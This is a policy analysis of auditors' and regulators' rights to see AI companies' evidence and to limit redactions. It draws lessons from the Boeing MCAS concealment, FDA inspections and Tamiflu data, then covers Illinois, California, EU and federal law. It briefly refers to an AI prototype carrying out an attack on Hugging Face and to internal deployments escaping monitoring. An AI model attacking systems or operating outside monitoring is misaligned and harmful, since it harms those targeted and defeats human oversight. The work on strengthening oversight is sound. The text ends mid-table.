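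Boeing later changed MCAS so that it could operate at nearly all speeds, including around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group, a separately staffed and managed part of the FAA that decided how much training pilots needed.

In August 2016 the group provisionally accepted a course that pilots could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing estimated that requiring training in a full flight simulator instead would cost $243.6 million. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague in a chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted that the two men then deliberately hid the change from the group.

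A week after the chat, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the group's draft report because it was outside the "normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January. That description had been accurate in 2015, but the software change had made it false. The group agreed, and its July 2017 report did not mention MCAS. The manuals and training materials that pilots at US airlines received did not mention it either.

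The group learned of the change only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, which repeatedly forced the nose down.

The House committee staff found that other important information had also failed to reach the FAA:

| Information | Who at Boeing knew | What happened to it |
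|---|---|---|
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and called the result "catastrophic" | Four employees authorised to act for the FAA, among others | No evidence that any of the four told the FAA |
| MCAS might activate repeatedly or act on faulty sensor data | An authorised employee, who raised it inside Boeing in 2016 | Boeing did not properly address it, and the employee did not tell the FAA |
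| An alert for disagreement between two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft | An authorised employee, among others | Boeing went on delivering the aircraft, and the employee did not tell the FAA |

Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds, so the simulator result cast doubt on an assumption behind the design. Yet Boeing had no duty to share the result. The Department of Transportation's inspector general likewise found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but also that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's authorised staff were independent enough.

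The investigations differ on how widely the blame extends. The House report describes a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and criticises the FAA for weak oversight and poor communication between its own offices. The Department of Justice said the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The findings differ partly because prosecutors needed evidence of intentional deceit, whereas the House staff also counted silence that broke no rule. Such silence matters at least as much as deceit in designing an audit, because a ban on lying would not have made Boeing disclose the simulator result to the FAA.

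### How the Boeing prosecution ended

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the case. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, equal to the amount Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company with any chance of escaping detection can still expect to profit. Compensation made the total far larger, but Boeing owed it only because two aircraft had crashed.

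The Department of Justice also decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because other employees had told different FAA staff about the change to MCAS. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. A monitor might not have prevented the breach, but would probably have noticed it sooner.

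By then, a jury had acquitted the former chief technical pilot of all charges, in March 2022, according to an update to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. Boeing's admissions therefore bind the company but do not establish that he committed a crime.

In May 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the case against Boeing in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms, and a judge dismissed it that November. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge said he lacked the authority to refuse, although in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit later rejected a challenge by victims' families in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). More than seven years after the second crash, nobody has been convicted of deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

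As in aviation, AI technology changes after the first briefing, and the regulator depends on the developer's engineers to understand it. AI oversight could also be split among several bodies, as it was in aviation. OpenAI's pilots involve four outside organisations with different tasks, and a change that OpenAI mentions to one might undermine a conclusion another has already reached. The safest rule would require a company to tell every assessor who relied on a fact when it changes. An assessor who agreed to omit something from a report should also be able to restore it if the reason for omitting it no longer holds.

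A US law passed in December 2020 instructed the FAA to require aircraft manufacturers to disclose certain safety-critical information and keep those disclosures up to date. In January 2024, the FAA proposed a rule to implement this requirement. AI companies could follow a similar rule, but someone would first have to define what counts as safety-critical in a model. This is harder than for aircraft, where everyone recognises that flight controls are vital, because nobody can yet say which of the many changes during a training run will matter.

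### When refusing an inspection makes a drug illegal

US law bans the sale of adulterated drugs, which are usually impure or badly made. Since 2012, a drug has also counted as adulterated if the factory's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can therefore act against a drug without showing that anything is wrong with it. AgencyIQ's *FDA finalizes guidance extending inspection authority to medical devices* calls the rule "a powerful bargaining tool". Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

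The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of conduct that can break the rule. A factory might leave an inspector in a conference room without documents, or send its staff home and claim that it is not producing anything. It might remove columns from a spreadsheet before handing it over, or lock the file so the inspector cannot sort the data. Providing only some of the requested records can also count. The AI company in the earlier example would have broken a similar rule if it had left 50 test runs out of its answer to a request for "all runs", unless it had a reasonable explanation.

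The FDA treats unreasonable redaction as limiting an inspection, and defines it as hiding information that its inspectors are entitled to see. A company may generally black out material outside the FDA's authority, such as prices and most financial, sales and personnel data. Inspectors can see manufacturing secrets that bear on whether the drug is safe and lawful, but other laws restrict what the FDA can then make public, which protects those secrets from competitors.

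Companies can defend a delay by giving a reasonable explanation. They may need time to translate records or collect them from another site, and they can require an inspector to wear protective clothing before entering a sterile area. The guidance is not legally binding, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. But its examples give both sides something to cite, which AI evaluators lack when they argue with a company over whether access is "sufficient".

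A version of the adulteration rule would suit AI models that companies want to sell. A developer that blocked an inspection could not release the model or would have to withdraw it. Developers now face no such consequence when an AI evaluator declines to give an opinion. The regulator might still hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses relied on, just as a drug regulator might hesitate to remove a drug with no substitute. Smaller penalties, such as a freeze on new customers, would make the threat more believable.

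The rule would not affect a model the company never intended to sell, such as the OpenAI prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. For internal models, the penalty would have to restrict the company's right to train or run them. A ban also could not recall a model whose weights the company had already published, so inspectors need to examine open-weight models before release.

### Tamiflu and the full study reports

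Regulators can see all the evidence about a medicine while doctors and outside researchers see very little of it. Roche's flu drug Tamiflu is the best-known example. In 2003, a paper that pooled ten trials sponsored by Roche reported that the drug roughly halved chest complications that needed antibiotics. Eight of the trials had never appeared in full in a journal. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the paper in its 2006 review, and governments bought the drug in bulk in case of a pandemic, with the UK alone spending £424 million.

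In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's conclusion about complications depended on trials its reviewers had not seen. The reviewers asked Roche for the data, and Roche offered access on condition of confidentiality. The reviewers declined and withdrew their earlier conclusion because they could not check it. After a long public campaign, Roche released its full clinical study reports in 2013.

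A clinical study report contains a trial's plan, methods and detailed results, and can run to thousands of pages. Cochrane's 2014 review of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, drew on 107 of these reports. It found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and caused nausea and vomiting. It found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions. The reports also showed how each trial had identified pneumonia. This mattered because Tamiflu appeared to reduce pneumonia when patients reported it themselves, but not in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.

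The argument continued after the full reports became available. In 2015, Roche-funded researchers analysed individual patient data and found that treated patients with confirmed flu had fewer chest complications and hospital admissions. Cochrane had analysed all participants, including those who turned out to have another illness. With the full reports, reviewers could debate definitions and methods instead of having to decide whether to trust a summary.

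The FDA received detailed trial data before it approved Tamiflu in 1999, and the US label warned that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. The regulator was more cautious than much of the published literature. Similarly, an AI regulator with a complete audit report could reach a sound judgement while customers and researchers still relied on a company's more favourable summary.

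### Policy 0070 and the cost of a redaction

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted Policy 0070 in 2014, after years of pressure for access to trial data. Under the policy, it publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine across the European Union. The agency uses the complete reports to assess the medicine, and the company proposes a redacted version for the public. For each piece of text it wants to remove as commercially confidential, the company must explain specifically how publication would harm its legitimate economic interests. It must also explain how it has protected patients' identities.

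The EMA compares each proposed redaction with the full text and can reject it, for example because the information is already public. A company that disagrees can go to court to try to stop publication. In the first year of publication, the EMA accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions companies proposed. The accepted redactions appeared on roughly 1 in 10,000 of the 1.3 million pages it published.

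This procedure could be applied to AI with few changes, provided that someone outside the company holds the full text and has the power to refuse a redaction. When METR found that Anthropic had redacted most of the most informative evidence, METR could tell readers but could not overrule the company. AI reports would also need to allow redaction of ways to defeat a safeguard, a ground there is little need for under Policy 0070. The same reviewer could check these redactions line by line.

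Checking each redaction takes staff and time. The EMA stopped publishing most clinical reports in 2018 as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It made an exception for Covid-19 products and resumed publishing other reports in stages from 2023. Even in normal times, reports appear some time after a medicine's approval. This delay matters more for an AI model that its developer may replace within months than for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades.

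Clinical reports also follow a standard structure, and researchers write a trial's plan before they know the results. A reader can therefore check whether the company reported the outcomes it planned to measure. Until AI companies have to produce a complete report in an agreed form, a rule on redaction would apply only to what they chose to write.

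## What AI laws entitle auditors and regulators to see

Drug regulators can insist on a complete report because the law entitles them to one. Most AI evaluators still see only what a company agrees to show them, but two laws have begun to change this. From 2028, Illinois will entitle private auditors to the material they need for their audits. The European Union has given similar rights to a regulator, the European Commission, which can also demand access to the model.

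### Who must have an audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 7 July 2026. It is the first US law to require large AI developers to undergo outside audits, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

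A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory whose combined revenue doesn't exceed that threshold is exempt, however much it spends on training and however capable its models are.

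The company must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. After receiving the report, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it hires its first auditor late in 2028, the public may see nothing until 2029. An annual audit is also slow compared with AI development. OpenAI began training the models behind the Hugging Face attack in May and June 2026, and the attack happened in July.

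Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the findings. If Anthropic still owns its stake in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit, but OpenAI could. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.

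### What the Illinois audit covers

The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, although the law firms Latham & Watkins and Cooley both describe the audit as covering the whole Act. Other sections deal with incident reports, registration and whistleblowers. For example, an auditor would not have to check whether the company had reported a serious incident to the state within 72 hours, unless the company had promised this in its own safety policy.

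Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow such a policy, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. The company chooses the thresholds and the precautions.

When an audit checks whether a company kept its own safety promises, companies that promise little can get better results, and a clean result does not mean that a model is safe. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that gives a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, and then releases one. The auditor must report a material deviation. If another company promises only to "consider" test results showing this danger before a release, considers them briefly, and releases an equally dangerous model, the auditor may have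 to report that it complied.

Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could widen the audit. An auditor could argue that checking compliance includes checking whether the company's public safety claims are true. The company could reply that the Act requires the auditor to assess internal controls in detail but requires nothing comparable for models. The auditor has the better argument when a claim is specific, such as a stated failure rate, because nobody can tell whether the company broke the rule without checking the figure.

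### Who decides what is "reasonably necessary"

The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of documents the company published under it. In the UK, a financial auditor can demand whatever "he thinks necessary". The Illinois Act does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the company will decide first, because it holds the material. A judge could overrule the company, but only if the state's attorney general brings a case. British auditors can ask a court for an order themselves, but the Illinois Act gives auditors no way to do so.

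The Act does not define "materials" or state whether they include models. An auditor who wants to test a model could point out that the Act does not count letting an outsider evaluate a model as deploying it. Lawmakers evidently expected outsiders to have such access, and a company can grant it without triggering the duties that come with a release. The company could reply that the Act covers outside model testing elsewhere, among the subjects the framework must describe, and leaves the terms to the company.

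What an auditor is entitled to see probably depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to running certain tests before release, the auditor needs the test records and, if those look doubtful, perhaps a chance to repeat the tests. If the framework commits it to filtering weapons instructions out of the training data, the auditor has a good claim to samples of that data, but the claim is weak without such a commitment. Auditors would seldom need the model weights to judge whether staff followed a policy.

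The right to materials does not clearly include a right to question people. This is a serious omission, since METR learned of OpenAI's earlier message boards by talking to researchers. An auditor could argue that generally accepted auditing standards, which the Act requires auditors to follow, involve asking staff questions. But an employee who declined to answer would not break the Act.

In the earlier example of the incomplete deployment list, an Illinois auditor would have a strong argument for seeing the computing records if the company's framework promised to monitor every internal deployment. If the framework promised only "appropriate monitoring", the company could argue that the list was enough.

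Legal privilege may cause further disputes. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of privilege in audits. The audit provisions do not mention privilege, so a company that sent its incident reviews through its lawyers might claim that the auditor has no right to see them.

### The restrictions a company may impose

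The company may restrict note-taking and stop the auditor from copying, keeping or removing materials. It may also require the auditor to work on its premises and keep what they learn confidential. It may impose these restrictions only to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety.

Companies already use these safeguards, but the Illinois Act does not say how far they can go. A company could ban all notes, and the lead auditor would still have to sign a report certifying the results. International nuclear inspectors have better protection, because a state's secrecy arrangements must still leave them able to give credible assurance.

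An auditor would have two good arguments against a total ban. Auditing standards require auditors to document their evidence, and a company cannot expect an auditor to follow those standards while preventing that documentation. The Act also exempts auditors' notes and work papers from freedom-of-information requests if they reach state officials, which would make little sense if lawmakers had expected auditors to have none. A sealed archive on the company's premises would satisfy both sides, but the Act does not require one. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but it has no similar duty to keep the evidence behind the report.

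### What happens if an Illinois company refuses

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Act's list of violations includes failing to have an independent audit and failing to follow the company's own framework, but not withholding material from the auditor. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the required access is not the audit the Act demands. The company would answer that it met the requirement because an auditor did the work and signed a report.

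Even the maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies, and the largest developers earn far more. The Act also does not make release depend on the audit. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

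The auditor's best protection may be the report, which must describe the information the auditor reviewed. A careful reader could notice if the report left out computing records, but the Act does not explicitly require the auditor to list what the company refused to provide.

### California, New York and Virginia

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, passed in 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but not to have it audited. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its system of outside evaluation.

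Two more California laws, both dated 9 September 2026, regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit. Companies have a modest reason to volunteer, because an audit that met the agency's standards counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system.

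The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. This rule would cover a voluntary audit of compliance with SB 53, but probably not a study of whether a model might escape human control, unless the study also judged legal compliance.

AB 1405 does not entitle auditors to see anything, but it is clearer than the Illinois Act about what happens when they lack access. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence, information, systems or access available. The auditor must also keep the documents that support the results for at least ten years. An auditor who checked the same framework for both states could face a conflict, because Illinois lets the company forbid the auditor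 to keep materials. The California report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it, so people outside the company may never learn of the gaps.

The law also deals with job talks like those Bak-Coleman found in METR's disclosures. Individuals may not seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit. An auditing firm may not assign someone who held a relevant post at the company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. Lawmakers dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit.

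New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could therefore comply by describing that accurately.

Through HB 797, Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to study and recommend how the state could license independent AI auditors. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

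### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest access rights to the regulator. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to hand over the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It can also request information on behalf of its scientific panel of independent experts if the panel shows that it needs the information.

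Article 92 goes further and lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself, either when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A warning from the scientific panel can prompt an investigation.

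The Commission can demand access through an API, which lets software query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording is broad enough for the Commission to ask for tests that use weights or activations, though the article does not mention either. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. They would do much the same work as independent auditors, but the Commission would choose them and hold the right of access.

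The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Refusing access to the model carries the same maximum. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, roughly 200 times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, and providers can challenge them in the EU's Court of Justice.

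Because these fines apply to negligence, they could give companies a reason to check their answers before replying. If the Commission asked for every internal deployment and the company sent the list of 400 without checking it against its computing records, the company could be liable for the missing 12 even if nobody had meant to hide them.

Neither article mentions interviewing employees or entering a company's offices, which inspectors in other industries rely on. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that the Commission therefore has no power over a prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission might reply that it needs the records of earlier training to assess a model that the company later sold, but that argument would not cover a prototype that never led to a product.

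### What the Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their obligations under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that month. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act until the EU adopts formal technical standards, but a company that doesn't follow it must show compliance in some other adequate way. The Code therefore influences what the Commission expects, even though it is not binding.

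Companies that sign the part on systemic risk agree to test their models themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they make reasonable efforts but cannot find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The companies first judge for themselves whether either exception applies, though the Commission can question their reasoning.

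The Code says that evaluators should have suitable access, which may include a model's activations or a version with few safeguards. How much access is suitable is open to dispute, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed access levels to try to settle it. The Code also says that after releasing a model, companies should give enough outside evaluators free access to its most capable versions to help find risks that earlier tests missed.

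An evaluator who thinks the access is inadequate cannot enforce the Code, but can complain publicly or alert the Commission, which can then use its own powers. The possible consequences are therefore more serious than under AEF-1, where the only one is a bad checklist, but the evaluator has to persuade the Commission to act.

### Auditors' access and regulators' access

| Law or code | Who has the right | Material | Limits | Sanction |
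|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | An auditor whom the company hires | All materials "reasonably necessary", including full versions of published documents | Compliance with Section 10; the company's security restrictions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if a court finds that the audit did not meet the Act's terms |
| Illinois Act | State emergency agency and attorney general | Redacted audit report, incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments | No express right to the full report or the model | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for failing to send a required document |
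| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must report gaps in access | None guaranteed | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law | An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration |
| EU AI Act | European Commission and the experts it appoints | Documents, other information, the model and its source code | A stated purpose; for evaluations, insufficient documents or a systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
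| EU Code of Practice | Nobody by law; signatories promise access to evaluators they choose | Suitable access to the model and information about it | Exceptions for similar models and for a lack of qualified evaluators | None directly; the Commission can enforce the underlying Act |

In Illinois, the auditor can see more than state officials can, because they are entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Officials may therefore be unable to tell whether the auditor overlooked something important, and nobody with authority over the company has a clear right to the evidence that would show it. In finance, the PCAOB avoids this problem by reading auditors' work papers.

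In the EU, the Commission can see more than an outside evaluator can, but only if it decides to look. It oversees many providers with a limited staff, and it might not ask for a record it doesn't know exists. An embedded evaluator might come across that record in a week. Illinois law at least guarantees that someone will examine each large developer every year.

The two systems would work better together. A private auditor could find the 12 unmonitored deployments, and a regulator with the auditor's full report could then demand the records and fine the company if they were incomplete. So far, no law combines an annual audit with a regulator's right to see everything the auditor saw.

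### The bills before Congress

The only federal measure in place is the voluntary White House accord, which gives auditors no legal right to any material. Stan reports that signatories have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who started work at the hiring deadline could therefore have no such standards to check against for the first month.

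Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act if the state finds that the federal requirements on incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits are at least substantially equivalent. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it does not require anything. A company relying on an equivalent federal rule would still violate the Illinois Act if it failed to meet the federal terms.

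Congress is considering three main proposals. The oldest is the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. As originally written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit of every developer that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own framework, much as in Illinois.

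Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would face a harder test. A licensed verification organisation would assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to a safety audit, and a company could not pass merely by keeping weak promises. But the verifier would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

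The original bill would also have given verifiers a strong reason to be thorough. It required the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that accepted poor access and missed a danger as a result could have lost its licence.

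According to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, assessments would take place at least every six months, with timely access to unredacted material. The maximum civil penalty under the bill's transparency and reporting rules, which include the annual audit, would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A violation lasting 30 days could bring a penalty of $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

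*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act still relies on independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original Republican co-lead, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

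Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give AI evaluators the leverage that financial auditors already have. A company that refused access could be unable to sell the model if the regulator rejected applications based on incomplete evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, they would not depend on the company for continued access. Testing before internal deployment would also cover models that companies never sell. It might still miss a model that caused harm during training, as OpenAI's prototype may have done, depending on when internal deployment begins under the law.

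Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but call its timetable its biggest problem. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028, six months after the Illinois audit requirement begins.

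## Rules on redaction

An auditor with a legal right to see every record may still be able to publish little of what the records contain, because the company usually reads the report first and can remove parts of it. Some removals are justified. A report that printed a working way around a safeguard would help attackers, and one that quoted a private interview could get an employee fired. But a company can also remove a finding because it is embarrassing, and readers who see only a blacked-out line cannot tell why the text was removed.

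### Legitimate grounds and unwelcome findings

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Laws and contracts also include privacy and public safety as grounds for redaction. Each of these grounds can justify removing details, but seldom justifies removing the conclusion that the details support.

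| Ground | What a company could fairly remove | What should usually stay |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods; the computing power behind an unreleased model | Failure rates; whether staff followed the policy |
| Security | Prompts that defeat a safeguard; names of poorly protected systems | That the safeguard failed, and how often |
| Privacy | Names of staff; customers' conversations | What the auditor learned from them, in general terms |
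| Public safety | Weapon-making steps that a model wrote during a test | That the model wrote them, and how much they would help a novice |

In the earlier monitoring example, the auditor would report that 12 deployments had no monitoring and produced 20% of all outputs. The company could fairly remove the names of those deployments, since an attacker could use them to find where to work unnoticed. It might also remove the computing totals, which a competitor could use to estimate the size of a new model. Readers would still learn the auditor's finding that 20% of outputs went unmonitored, provided the company left that figure in.

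The company might object that the 20% figure is itself useful to an attacker. That would justify withholding the figure until staff have connected the 12 deployments to a monitor, but not permanently.

One way to judge a redaction is to ask how publishing the information would hurt the company. Publishing a training method could let competitors copy it, whereas publishing a failure rate hurts mainly because customers and regulators would think less of the model, and the purpose of the audit is to help them judge it. Another way is to check whether the company publishes the same kind of information when the results are good. If it advertised a failure rate of 0.1% for one model, it has little basis for calling the next model's 6% a trade secret.

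Redactions are harder to judge when they cover failed methods, because US trade secret law can protect knowledge of what does not work. A competitor who learns that a method failed saves the cost of trying it. A detailed account of why a safety technique failed might therefore qualify as a trade secret, though the fact that the model is unsafe would not.

A public version can also mislead without containing anything false. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one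 leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Even if the figures behind the estimate were sensitive, the company's doubt about it was not, and the company could have disclosed that doubt in one more sentence.

### The Illinois clause and SB 53

Under Section 10(g) of the Illinois General Assembly's Act, a developer may redact the documents it has to publish only when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The Act does not list privacy or avoiding embarrassment as grounds for redaction, though redactions required by privacy laws would come under the last ground.

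The list of grounds for redaction is narrower than the list for restrictions on the auditor's work. To protect "confidential business information", a company may stop an auditor from copying a file, but it may redact a passage on commercial grounds only to protect a trade secret.

A company that redacts something must describe the character of the redaction and the justification for it in the published version, and must keep the original information for five years. It can leave out any part of the description that would reveal the secret. This exception is sometimes necessary. In its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. But a company could also use the exception to stay vague about the redactions that readers most need explained.

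California's SB 53 has almost the same clause, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to describe redactions and five-year retention period. But SB 53 requires no audit, so a company can comply without any outsider comparing the published text with the original. The Illinois Act entitles the auditor to the unredacted version of everything the company publishes under it.

The Illinois auditor also has a reason to make the comparison. The audit covers compliance with Section 10, which includes the redaction clause. An auditor who found that a company had blacked out an unflattering test result without valid grounds could therefore report a material deviation.

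That check does not work for the audit report, because the company redacts it after the auditor has finished. Next year's auditor could review those redactions, since the company must keep the full report, but by then a redacted finding would be a year old and the company might have replaced the model.

The retention periods also differ. The company must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, but it must keep the redacted parts of other documents for only five years. If a model released in 2028 is still in use in 2034, the company could already have deleted the only complete copy of the report published at its release.

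### What Illinois officials can obtain

Section 10(d)(4) requires the company to send the state's emergency agency and the attorney general a copy of the redacted audit report. If officials ask for access to the report, the same paragraph entitles them to it "with redactions". The public can already read a redacted copy on the company's website, so officials may gain nothing by asking.

Section 15(f)(3) exempts any unredacted audit report in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected the state to hold complete reports at least sometimes. The exemption does not let officials demand the report, but it weakens the case for redacting their copy, because a competitor could not use such a request to obtain a trade secret from the state's files.

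Other powers partly fill this gap. If the attorney general sued for a civil penalty, the court could order the company to produce the full report, probably under a confidentiality order. An unjustified redaction might be grounds for such a suit, because the Act penalises a company that fails to publish a "compliant" document. The attorney general can also subpoena documents under a separate Illinois consumer fraud law. A false safety claim to paying customers might justify a subpoena, but a doubtful redaction in an audit report might not.

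Under all these routes, officials would have to suspect a problem before they could read the report meant to reveal it. An employee's tip or a vague justification might make them suspicious, but neither is as dependable as receiving the full report every year. The company's own submissions do not replace the full report, because the Act requires only summaries of the company's internal-use assessments and a "short and plain" statement about each serious incident.

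### The Digital Services Act

The European Union solved this problem for large online platforms in 2022 with the Digital Services Act, which has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure would suit AI audits well, although an AI company comes under those rules only if it runs such a service, and the audits cover the service rather than the training of models.

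Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer their oral and written questions, which the Illinois Act does not clearly require. The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. If they could not audit something, they must explain why in the report. They must keep the company's secrets, but this duty must not harm the audit or the regulators' supervision.

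Article 42 requires the company to send the report to the European Commission and to the regulator in the EU country where it is based, without undue delay once the report is complete. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that could seriously weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must send both authorities the complete report and a statement of its reasons.

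| | SB 53 | Illinois Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
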